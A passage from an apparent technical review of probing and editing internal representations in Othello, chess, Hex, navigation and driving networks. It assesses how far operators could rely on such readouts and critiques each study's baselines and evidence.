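Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the result depended on one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The models did worse at predicting two moves in a row, with error rates of roughly 3% to 6%.

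The researchers looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than decoding squares. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes gave, but that is hard to justify, because two models that had merely recorded the same list of moves would also resemble each other. The models they compared had also learned from only 20,000 games, and with that little training data, roughly a quarter to a third of their predictions on random games were illegal. The study is good evidence that many kinds of network can learn the rules, but weaker evidence about what those networks represent.

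Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied individual neurons in the original kind of network. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep predicted the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7. Some of these neurons respond when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal.

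They then silenced the neurons that matched a given pattern. If the trees are right, this should suppress a move that is legal because of that pattern, but not the same move when a different pattern makes it legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the matching cases and 0.8% of the others. This roughly tenfold difference supports the trees. But in more than nine out of ten matching cases the probability did not fall that far, so other parts of the network must also contribute to predicting these moves.

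Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network contains a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that a linear probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they conclude that there is only one linear copy. But a probe that always answered "empty" should score higher than 33%, so the new probe may have been badly fitted.

### A warning from chess

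The Othello edits do not guarantee that a decoded board matters in other games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes 24 networks trained to predict chess moves, with different training games and objectives. The networks trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But an opponent that picked legal moves to provoke mistakes could force an illegal move from most of the 24 networks in nearly every game.

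A linear probe read the contents of each square from the last layer. If the networks chose their moves from the decoded board, moves that made the probe misread the board should also have made the networks reply illegally. But moves chosen to maximise the probe's error were mostly poor at provoking illegal replies, and were sometimes worse at it than the moves that the network itself predicted.

In the networks trained on the largest sets of games, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies that this attack provoked would have been legal on the decoded board. An operator watching the readout would therefore usually have seen a board on which the network's move was also illegal.

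Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. That may go too far, because they read the board from the last layer. The move is largely determined by then, and the board could remain readable there after earlier layers have used it. The successful Othello edits also changed earlier layers. Li and colleagues edited from layer 4 onwards, and Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the directions that would most improve the probe and the move prediction were almost at right angles, but so are most pairs of directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Still, their result is a good reason to repeat the editing test for each new network instead of assuming that the Othello result carries over.

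### AlphaZero and chess concepts

The best-known probes of networks that play to win date from 2018 to 2022. Much of the later work on games has concerned move predictors like those above, although researchers have also probed and edited agents that solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learns chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A separate search procedure explores possible continuations, using the network to judge them, and picks the move.

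In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked in the network's activations for facts that a player has to work out from the board. Decoding where the pieces stand would prove very little, because the network's input already contains the current board and the seven before it. The researchers wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate, and added the scores for things like mobility and king safety that make up the evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.

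Researchers trained linear probes on a game-playing network's activations for up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. Each of the network's 20 blocks of layers produces 16,384 activations, so the researchers penalised large weights to make each probe rely on a small share of them. They compared the results with probes on the raw input and with probes trained to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input, which shows that the network had computed information relevant to those concepts.

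They repeated this for versions of the network saved over a million training steps, always with the same positions, so any change in the scores reflected a change in the network. The probe for Stockfish's total score did badly at first and began to improve after about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, it reached an R² above 0.75 by the tenth block. Many other concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing fast.

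Concepts also differed in where they were readable. The probe for an opponent's mating threat improved throughout the network, so the network computes at least one move ahead before the search begins. Threats in general and the balance of material were most readable in early blocks and became less readable in later ones, so a readout from only the last block would have missed them.

Probe scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout, and many of the low-scoring concepts involved pawns. AlphaZero may still take pawns into account. There are usually many of them on the board, and a probe restricted to a few activations may be unable to collect information spread over many squares.

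The most interesting failures came from the probe for Stockfish's total score. McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where its prediction was furthest from the true score. In all 12 of these where it rated White too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for an imminent capture, because its search will, but AlphaZero's network has to account for some of these exchanges itself. The probe may therefore have reflected AlphaZero's evaluation accurately even where it mispredicted Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues did not change the activations, so they could not show that AlphaZero used any of these concepts.

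### Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. Again, the agent sees the whole board, here 9 × 9 cells, and pieces never move or change colour.

The researchers probed for nine patterns that people teach to beginners. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the pieces. For each pattern, they generated about 2,500 boards with and without it, using the same number of pieces in both. As a baseline, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the geometry. They then measured how much better the probe did on the real boards.

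The advantage was large when the pattern was already connected to the edges and could win at once, and slightly smaller when it would only help later. It was small for patterns called ladders, because the baseline probe could detect those too. Ladders lie along the edge of the board and can occur in fewer positions, which probably makes them easy to recognise without any knowledge of Hex.

To test the agent's behaviour on each pattern, the researchers built 100 boards on which it would lose unless it replied correctly. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The other two patterns mark cells that are pointless to fill, and the agent filled such cells in a quarter of the tests. It had little reason to avoid them, because a slow win earned the same reward as a quick one. An agent's failure to act on a fact therefore does not prove that it fails to represent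 that fact.

The agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a winning reply first, and the network learns the pattern later by imitating the search. For part of training, someone reading only the network's activations would have missed patterns that the program as a whole was already using. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether errors in the readout lead to errors in play.

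### Capture the Flag

In board games, these agents don't need to remember where the pieces are. In Capture the Flag, players run through a maze or across open ground, steal the other team's flag and carry it home. Tagging the carrier makes them drop the flag. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a version of this game on maps that changed every time. Each agent had a recurrent memory and received only the image from its own viewpoint and the game points.

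The researchers extracted 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine at each moment, and fitted a linear classifier to predict each one from the agent's internal state. Some facts concerned the present ("Do I have the flag?"), some the past ("Did I see my teammate recently?") and some the future ("Will I be in the opponent's base soon?"). During training, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and teammates.

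A single neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games one neuron carried it. An operator could read such a neuron without a probe.

The classifier scored 91% at detecting when both flags lay dropped away from their bases. This score is the probability that the classifier rates a random moment when the fact is true higher than a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. The score for the comparison agent, which was trained by playing against itself, was 70%. That agent was apparently the version rewarded only for winning, which hardly learned to play, so it serves much the same purpose as an untrained network.

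A classifier that scores 91% can still raise many false alarms. For example, it might catch 80% of the true cases and raise an alarm in 15% of the others. If both flags were astray 1% of the time, this classifier would raise 80 correct alarms and 1,485 false ones in 10,000 moments.

It is also unclear how much of this state the agent had to remember. The screen displayed some information about the flags' status, and comparing the agent with another cannot show whether it read that display or recalled earlier events. The question of whether the agent recently saw a teammate tests memory more clearly, because a single image cannot answer it once the teammate is out of view. Jaderberg and colleagues report that their agent's internal state encoded facts about the past particularly well.

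## What has been read from navigation agents?

Memory is easier to test in agents that cannot see. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained such agents to find their way through houses. Anything the agents' activations contain about a particular house's walls must come from moving around in that house and remembering what happened.

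### Navigating blind

The agent moves through simulated copies of real houses. At the start of each trip it receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of where it stands. At every step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. A sensor gives its exact position and heading relative to the start. The agent has no camera or sense of touch. Training rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, and does not involve maps.

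The network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with a memory of 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about two billion steps, then tested it on 1,008 trips in buildings it had never encountered. It reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as an earlier agent with a depth camera (94.0%).

The blind agent took longer routes than the agent with the camera. The usual measure of efficiency divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route and counts a failed trip as zero. On this measure, the blind agent averaged 62.9% and the agent with the camera 83.0%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even when an oracle supplied the direction to turn. The blind agent also spends most of its time near walls, but it evidently uses a better strategy than this program.

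To find out how much the agent relies on memory, the researchers rebuilt its memory at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The agent had not trained under this restriction, so the 1,000-step figure is rough. But agents trained with a 256-step memory also did worse than the unrestricted agent.

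### Collisions and past positions

The agent has no sense of touch, so it can detect a collision only when it tries to move forward and doesn't get as far as expected. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Wijmans and colleagues refitted the probe with a penalty that pushed it to use few neurons, and ten of the 3,072 were enough for 96% accuracy.

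They compare this with 50% for random guessing but don't report the score for always choosing the most common answer. The inference is also easy, since it only requires comparing two successive positions. Still, ten numbers are few enough for an operator to watch.

Since the agent's present position is part of its input, its past positions are a better test of memory. The researchers trained a small nonlinear network to predict the displacement between the agent's position now and its position k steps away,

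f(memory at time t) ≈ s(t + k) − s(t)

where s is the position and k is negative for the past. For 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre. The same kind of decoder given a memory from an unrelated trip was off by 3.2 metres.

The decoded predictions of the future were better than this baseline ten steps ahead. Further ahead, their errors were no smaller in metres and were larger in proportion to the distance moved. The largest errors came when the agent was about to turn back. An agent would not normally take a route it already knew was a dead end, so its memory is unlikely to contain the retreat in advance.

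### Floor maps

At the end of each trip, a larger decoder tried to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, marking each cell of a grid as free or blocked. It covered only the area within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two maps have in common divided by the area that either one covers:

IoU = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|

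The average IoU was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same kind of path, so training clearly made the floor plan easier to recover. The maps are still rough. If the predicted and true areas were equal in size, an IoU of 32.5% would mean that about half of each overlapped.

The decoder also adds information that did not come from the agent's memory. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even though the agent had never touched that wall. The decoder had learned from many other houses that walls often come in such pairs. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the memory alone is not sufficient for these predictions. An operator looking at the plan could not tell which walls the agent had met and which the decoder had filled in. A decoder given only the list of visited positions would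 be a useful further baseline, because much of a floor plan can be guessed from a path.

### Transplanting a memory

In one experiment, an agent travels from a start to a goal. A second agent of the same design then begins at the same start with the first agent's final memory instead of an empty one. The researchers trained the second agent to navigate with transplanted memories and tested it in houses where neither agent had trained.

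The recipient's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This somewhat overstates the transplant's benefit, because the researchers left out trips on which the first agent had failed. In a fairer comparison between recipients, one with a transplanted memory was 13 points more efficient than one with an empty memory or a memory from an untrained network, and its success rate was 4 points higher. It did equally well when travelling from the goal back to the start, so the memory isn't just a recording of actions.

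Most of the gain seems to come from leaving out unnecessary loops. The recipient also took small shortcuts through places where the first agent had not been. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the recipient's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the original path, little more than one step. In a harder version without the position sensor, recipients could often still complete trips of up to 5 metres using only the transplanted memory.

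The transplant is better evidence of a usable map than the floor plans are, because the recipient had to use the information to navigate. But the recipient learned to read the memory, just as a probe does. Its success shows that the memory contains enough information to plan a better route, but not whether the first agent would have used it in the same way.

### Forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues labelled detours by hand in 216 trips, defining a detour as any stretch of path that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the trips had at least one, and the average detour lasted 101 steps and covered 8 metres. Past positions on detours were harder to decode than other past positions. A separate decoder marked everywhere the agent had been, and its confidence was also lower along detours than along the rest of the path. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps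 what helps it reach the goal.

Part of this effect may come from how it was measured. The score divides the decoder's error by the distance between the present and past positions, and a loop brings the agent back near where it was, so the same error in metres gives a larger score. A decoder can also guess positions on a direct route by interpolating between the start and the present position, which does not work for a loop. The recipients' behaviour doesn't settle the question, since an agent that remembered a dead end would avoid it too. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the agent remembers the rest of its route.

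An operator faces the same problem whether the agent has forgotten the detour or the decoder can't find it. If a robot enters a side room, knocks something over and comes out again, a readout taken at the end of the trip may contain little trace of the visit. The operator would need a stored history like Deep Space 1's, with the readout saved at every step. Those saved readouts wouldn't help the robot remember the detour, so it might go into the same dead end the next time.

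### Agents that can see

Most robots have cameras, so it matters whether the result also holds for agents with cameras. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. They also used a second score, balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on free cells and accuracy on blocked cells.

| Agent | Score | Trained | Untrained |
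|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | IoU | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera | IoU | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained network did better on one score, and the trained agent did better on the other. The two IoU rows cannot be compared because the agents had different networks and were tested in different houses.

IoU is probably the less informative score here. A decoder that marks every cell as free gets an IoU equal to the share of cells that are free, and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. The untrained network's balanced accuracy of 53.1% is close to that, so its IoU of 42.9% may reflect little more than how much of the floor was open. The trained agent's balanced accuracy is almost nine points higher, which suggests that its memory has some information about the layout, though not much that this decoder could extract. Wijmans and colleagues say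 that the experiment is not convincing either way, and that seems right, since failing to find a map is weak evidence that none exists.

The transplant could not serve as an alternative, because the sighted agent already takes nearly the shortest route and a recipient would have little room to improve.

### Where am I?

A sighted agent's position is much easier to read from its activations than a floor plan is. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents to find goals in mazes from colour images. They divided each maze into 50 to 135 locations and fitted a linear probe to predict which one the agent was in. The table gives the probe's accuracy for an agent without memory, one with a plain LSTM, and one with a larger LSTM. The last agent also received its own velocity, last action and last reward, and learned to predict depth.

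| Maze | No memory | Plain LSTM | Larger LSTM with depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, moving goal | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, moving goal | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

The first column is a baseline, since an agent without memory can locate itself only from the current image. In the small maze with a fixed goal, this was enough for 64.3%. The maze agents were also tested in the same mazes they trained in, whereas the blind agents were tested in new houses.

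The probe outputs a probability for each location, so its output resembles a belief state and shows uncertainty that an operator would want to see. When the game moved the agent to a new starting point, the probabilities spread over many locations, then narrowed again as the agent looked around.

In the I-shaped maze, the probe read position most accurately from the plain LSTM agent, which scored 203 points. The larger agent scored 269, although the probe was 25 percentage points less accurate on it. Opposite arms of this maze look almost identical and require the same sequence of turns. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the better agents learned one policy for both arms and had little need to distinguish them. If so, low probe accuracy in this maze is not a sign of poor navigation.

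Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, decoded the distance and direction to the goal. Their agent included a network trained to track the agent's position from its movements. Some of that network's units came to resemble grid cells, neurons in mammals that fire at regularly spaced places. According to DeepMind, where much of the team worked, silencing these units made the agent navigate worse and made the decoded distance and direction less accurate. This result links the decoded values to the agent's behaviour. But the network was trained directly to track position, so the experiment is not evidence that reward alone produces this ability. The role of the grid-like units is in dispute. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, a 2023 study of similar networks, attributes position tracking to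 a different group of cells.

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed sighted agents that travel to a given point or search for a given object. They tested whether the agents' activations encoded, among other things, which places were reachable, where the agent had been and how far it was from its start. Probes of untrained networks sometimes did as well as probes of trained ones. The probes predicted collisions poorly, whereas probes of blind agents predicted them with 98% accuracy.

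### Why the floor plan might be missing

Sighted agents may not need a floor plan, since an agent that can see a wall doesn't have to remember it. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that training finds such easy solutions whenever they are available. Dwivedi and colleagues' poor results from probing for collisions fit this explanation. So does *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), in which an LSTM agent with rich visual input appeared, judging by its paths, to search by sight. The memory restriction used on the blind agents would test this directly. If a sighted agent performs just as well with only its last few observations, it isn't relying on a map built up over the whole trip.

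Wijmans and colleagues also suggest that the agent may store sparser information, such as which rooms connect to which, and get the details from its camera. A decoder that has to fill in every cell of a grid would do badly on such a memory. Probes for connections, such as whether the agent can get from the kitchen to the hall without passing through the bedroom, should then succeed where the floor-plan decoder failed.

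Alternatively, the memory may contain a full plan that the decoder could not extract. The sighted agent's decoder learned from one collection of houses instead of two. If training it on more houses widened the gap between trained and untrained networks, that would support this explanation. The type of decoder can also matter a great deal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), nonlinear probes recovered about 70% of the cells of a small grid world, and linear probes recovered far fewer.

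A modified transplant could distinguish the first explanation from the other two. It would give the sighted agent's memory to a blind agent, which has plenty of room to improve. If that agent found shorter routes than a blind agent given an untrained network's memory, the sighted agent must have stored information about the layout in some form.

### Results from 2025

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test, on a real robot, in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. They decoded a map of free and blocked space from the robot's memory, but only for a 3 × 3 metre area around it. The errors were large in the zone its sensors do not cover. A robot that remembered what it had just driven past should be able to fill in some of that zone, so the map may mostly reflect what the sensors were detecting at the time. Comparing these results with those of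 a probe on the raw sensor readings would help settle this.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used linear probes on recurrent agents to recover the agent's position relative to a fixed origin, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Probes for distance measured from the agent itself performed at chance, so success depended on the choice of coordinates, just as the Othello results depended on how the discs were labeled.

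Neither study recovers the layout of a whole building from a sighted agent's memory, so the null result of Wijmans and colleagues still stands. There is evidence that the location of a robot with a camera can be read from its activations, and weaker evidence that its immediate surroundings can be.

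## What has been read from driving networks and robot arms?

Driving networks and robot arms have to keep track of things that move, whereas a house stays still while an agent crosses it. A driving network has to track other vehicles and anticipate where they will go, and a robot arm has to detect that the cup it reached for has moved. Researchers have probed both kinds of network, and the most detailed study of driving is by Jeon and colleagues.

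### Forecasting other cars

The study covers three networks. Two are driving policies, one trained to imitate recorded drivers and the other trained by reward in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles at once and does not drive. All three learned from nine-second recordings of real traffic published by the robotaxi company Waymo. The two driving policies used about 90,000 scenes, excluding those with traffic lights or overpasses, which the simulator could not handle.

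Both policies take a list of numbers as input, not camera images. The list includes the speed, size and relative coordinates of up to 127 other vehicles, along with nearby points on a road map. The experiment therefore does not test whether a network can find a car in an image. The raw-input baseline is essential because a car's present coordinates are often enough to identify the right cell in the probe's grid. At 36 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in a second, less than the 12.5-metre width of one cell.

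The table shows how much the activation probe improves on the raw-input probe in macro F1. Macro F1 is the average of all the cells' F1 scores, so a rarely occupied cell counts as much as an often occupied one.

| Policy | Training scenes | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Imitation | 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
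| Imitation | 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Reward | 100 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Reward | 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Reward | 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 | −0.008 |

For the imitation policy, the one-second gain grew until 10,000 scenes and then fell slightly. The reward-trained policy had larger gains from the start, but between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes it lost nearly all of its advantage at three and four seconds. Its driving improved over the same range. It reached its goal in 99% of trips, up from 88%, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%. A policy's driving can therefore improve while the future positions of other cars become harder to read from its activations.

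Jeon and colleagues suggest that this policy learns to focus on the near future and its own plan. It also receives only the current time step as input, whereas the imitation policy receives five. SMART, whose only task is prediction, kept its gain out to four seconds.

All these gains are small. For the imitation policy, the probe's score for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while a similar probe for the policy's own future position scored above 0.50. Since the one-second gain at 10,000 scenes was 0.070, the raw-input probe must have scored below 0.03. That is surprisingly low, because a linear classifier given a car's coordinates can in principle find the nearest cell centre exactly, and many cars are in the same cell or an adjacent one a second later. The raw-input probe may have been badly fitted, in which case the table overstates what the policies add.

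In the imitation policy, other cars' positions were easier to read from an early layer, while the car's own position one second ahead was easier to read from a late layer, at least with 5,000 or more training scenes. An operator's display would have to draw on both layers.

### Which cars the forecasts cover

The improvement varied widely with how the vehicle was moving. With 80,000 training scenes, the imitation policy's activations improved one-second accuracy by 11.5 percentage points for vehicles going straight, 8.3 points for turning vehicles and 5.2 points for reversing ones. An operator would most want better predictions for turning vehicles, which are more likely to cross another car's path, but the readout helps less with them than with vehicles going straight. The training data probably explains much of the variation, since turning and reversing vehicles make up less than a fifth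 of it.

More data did make the activations more selective. With 100 scenes, the probe's advantage over the raw input depended little on how close another vehicle would soon be. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was concentrated on vehicles that would be nearby a second later, but among those it was no greater for vehicles approaching than for vehicles moving away.

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from 10,000 scenes at random. With all other vehicles gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. The recordings contain few cars driving alone, so the policies may have learned to use traffic as a cue to where the road goes. The effect shrank as the training data grew.

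### The last second before a collision

To find out whether the policies anticipated crashes, the researchers compared the probability the probe gave each grid cell in the seconds before a collision with that cell's average over whole episodes. If the policies anticipated crashes early, the probabilities around the other car would rise two, three or four seconds before the collision.

In the imitation policy, the signal was weak and scattered until the last ten time steps (one second), when it concentrated close to the car. The reward-trained policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to use. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes only about 29 km/h off a car's speed in one second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would still hit the obstacle.

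Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies register the dangerous vehicle too late. The result is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, because the sample contains only collisions. If a policy registers a danger three seconds ahead and brakes in time, that case is not in the sample. The late rise in the signal also may not be a forecast, since by then the other car is close and its coordinates are in the input. Running the same analysis on near misses would show whether the signal rises earlier when a policy avoids a crash.

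Either way, an operator watching this readout would have had about a second's warning before the crashes that occurred.

### Changing the forecast

The researchers then edited the forecasts to see whether the policy's own plan would respond. They took the early-layer activations g for one other vehicle and pushed them towards a chosen set of future cells:

g′ = g + (α / 4) Σ w(s), summed over s = 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds

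Here w(s) is the list of the probe's weights for the chosen cell s seconds ahead, and α sets the strength of the push. The network then ran its remaining layers on the edited activations, and a second probe read the network's own planned positions from a later layer.

Some edits put the other vehicle in the way, so the plan should have changed to avoid it. Others replaced a wrong forecast with the right one, so the plan should have improved. The table shows how often the decoded plan responded.

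| Network | Other vehicle put in the way | Wrong forecast corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reward | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The edits worked in a little over 60% of cases for each network. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where the edit cleared the road ahead.

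These results suggest that forecasts about other vehicles feed into the plan. But the plan is the output of a probe, and no car drove using the edited activations, so the experiment does not show that steering or braking would have changed. The claim that correct forecasts produce better plans is based on 34 cases, of which 20 (about 60%) succeeded. Jeon and colleagues also tried random edits in a few examples, and some did not change the plan while others made it worse. They do not report how often a random edit changes the plan, so it is hard to judge the 60% success rate.

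The grid limits all of these findings. A cell 12.5 metres wide covers about three lanes, so the readout often cannot distinguish a car in the next lane from one directly ahead. It can also change sharply when a car moves a few centimetres across a cell boundary. All the driving was also simulated, with perfect measurements of every visible vehicle.

### Motion predictors

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) had earlier probed three networks that, like SMART, forecast where road users will go. The inputs are a road user's recent movements, a map and the state of the traffic lights. Taş and Wagner sorted the movements into everyday categories, such as low, moderate or high speed, turning left or right, and accelerating or braking, and fitted linear probes to predict the category.

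When one of the networks was trained on Waymo's data, a probe for the speed category reached 94.5% accuracy. The accuracy was 75.3% when the network was trained on another collection, Argoverse 2, with recordings cut to the same length. Recent speed is part of the input, so a high accuracy shows only that the network has retained it, and Taş and Wagner report no probe on the raw input for comparison.

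Their edits to the activations are more informative. They took the difference between activations for slow and fast road users and added multiples of it to the activations for other road users. The predicted speed rose or fell almost in proportion. After some refinement, a setting of −50 reduced the predicted speed by roughly 50%. In one test, they halved the future speeds in the validation data to simulate more cautious driving, and a single adjustment to the activations cut the network's average error by almost two thirds. On Argoverse 2, where the probe was less accurate, the adjustment also had a much less regular effect.

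However, the directions overlap a great deal. The direction for "faster" was only 11.5 degrees from the one for "accelerating" and 10.9 degrees from the one for "vehicle rather than pedestrian", although unrelated directions in such a space are usually close to 90 degrees apart. The overlap makes sense because cars go faster than people on foot, but a display that showed these directions as separate readings could show a higher speed merely because something looked more like a car.

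### Networks that drive from a camera

All the networks above receive other vehicles' positions as numbers. A network that drives from a camera has to infer those positions from images, so decoding them from its activations would be a greater achievement, but there is much less evidence of such decoding.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that receives images from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to rewrite the planner's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike probes, which are fitted to known facts, these features have no meaning assigned in advance, so someone has to work out what each one stands for.

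Groups of features that tended to be active together matched the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so this is less impressive than it sounds. To measure how much the features depended on the camera image, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner with different instructions and past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other two inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds or so did not depend on the image. These shares depend on which instructions and motions the researchers combined, but they are a good reason to check whether a readout from this kind of planner reflects the road at all.

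Some of the features respond to changes in the road scene. Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn a green light red, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign shortened the path. A few features changed sharply in both cases. But when the researchers increased individual features directly, the effect on braking had the expected direction only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking was 0.172, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a poor guide to why the car brakes. The researchers compared only planned paths and did not test the planner in actual driving.

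*DRIFT* (2026) uses a much more powerful decoder, a language model that turns a driving network's intermediate features into a description of the scene. On METEOR, a score for how closely a text matches a reference, descriptions from camera features scored 64.38 and descriptions from LiDAR, a laser scanner, scored 63.47. The LiDAR descriptions scored less than one point lower even though LiDAR cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Scores of this kind reward fluent descriptions of typical scenes and barely change when the colour of a light is wrong, so they are little help in judging how far an operator could trust the text.

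### Presence and orientation

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and several groups now build driving systems on them. The study covers five models small enough to run on a car's own hardware, including one in two versions, but none drove during the experiments.

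The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was in the road, how many traffic barrels stood there, which of a truck's indicators was flashing, or whether a pedestrian was facing left or right. Because everything else in the image stayed the same, a linear probe could not succeed by detecting a correlated detail, such as the stripes of a crossing. They placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres, fitted probes to every layer, and tested them in a simulated town absent from the probes' training data.

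A model of this type divides an image into patches and computes activations for each one. One kind of probe received the activations averaged over all patches, which discards the layout of the image. If it succeeded, the researchers called the concept explicit. A second kind received separate averages for the left and right parts of the image. If only this probe succeeded, they called the concept implicit, because the activations retained enough layout to work out the answer but did not encode it directly.

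Presence was explicit in every model. At 5 to 20 metres, the probes were almost perfect from the middle of the vision component onwards, but were less accurate at 30 metres and beyond. The flashing indicator appeared later in the network. It was at most implicit in the vision component, but within one or two middle layers of the language component, the accuracy of the first kind of probe jumped from about 10% to 90% of the way between chance and perfect. This jump happened only at short distances.

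Results were worst for orientation. The direction a pedestrian faced was not explicit at any layer of any model, and the second kind of probe found it only partly, in some models, at close range. Results for a bicycle were better at short distances but close to chance from 20 metres on, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in under a second and a half. The way a pedestrian faces can be the first sign that they are about to step into the road, and no linear readout from these models would show it in time. The one model trained on driving questions had the same weakness.

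Theodoridis and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own answers. Sometimes the probe was almost perfect while the model did no better than chance, for example when one model had to identify which indicator was flashing on a truck 5 metres away. The information was in the last layer, but the model did not use it to answer, so an operator could not have relied on the probe to predict the model's answer.

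Other checks support the probes for the easier concepts. Adding or subtracting the probe's weights made a model leave a person out of its description of a scene, or mention two barrels instead of one. Probes trained on simulated images also detected pedestrians in real photographs with 82% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model. Accuracy at counting pedestrians ranged from 62% to 90%, but that test used only 52 photographs. There was no test on real photographs for orientation or indicators.

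### Readouts built in during training

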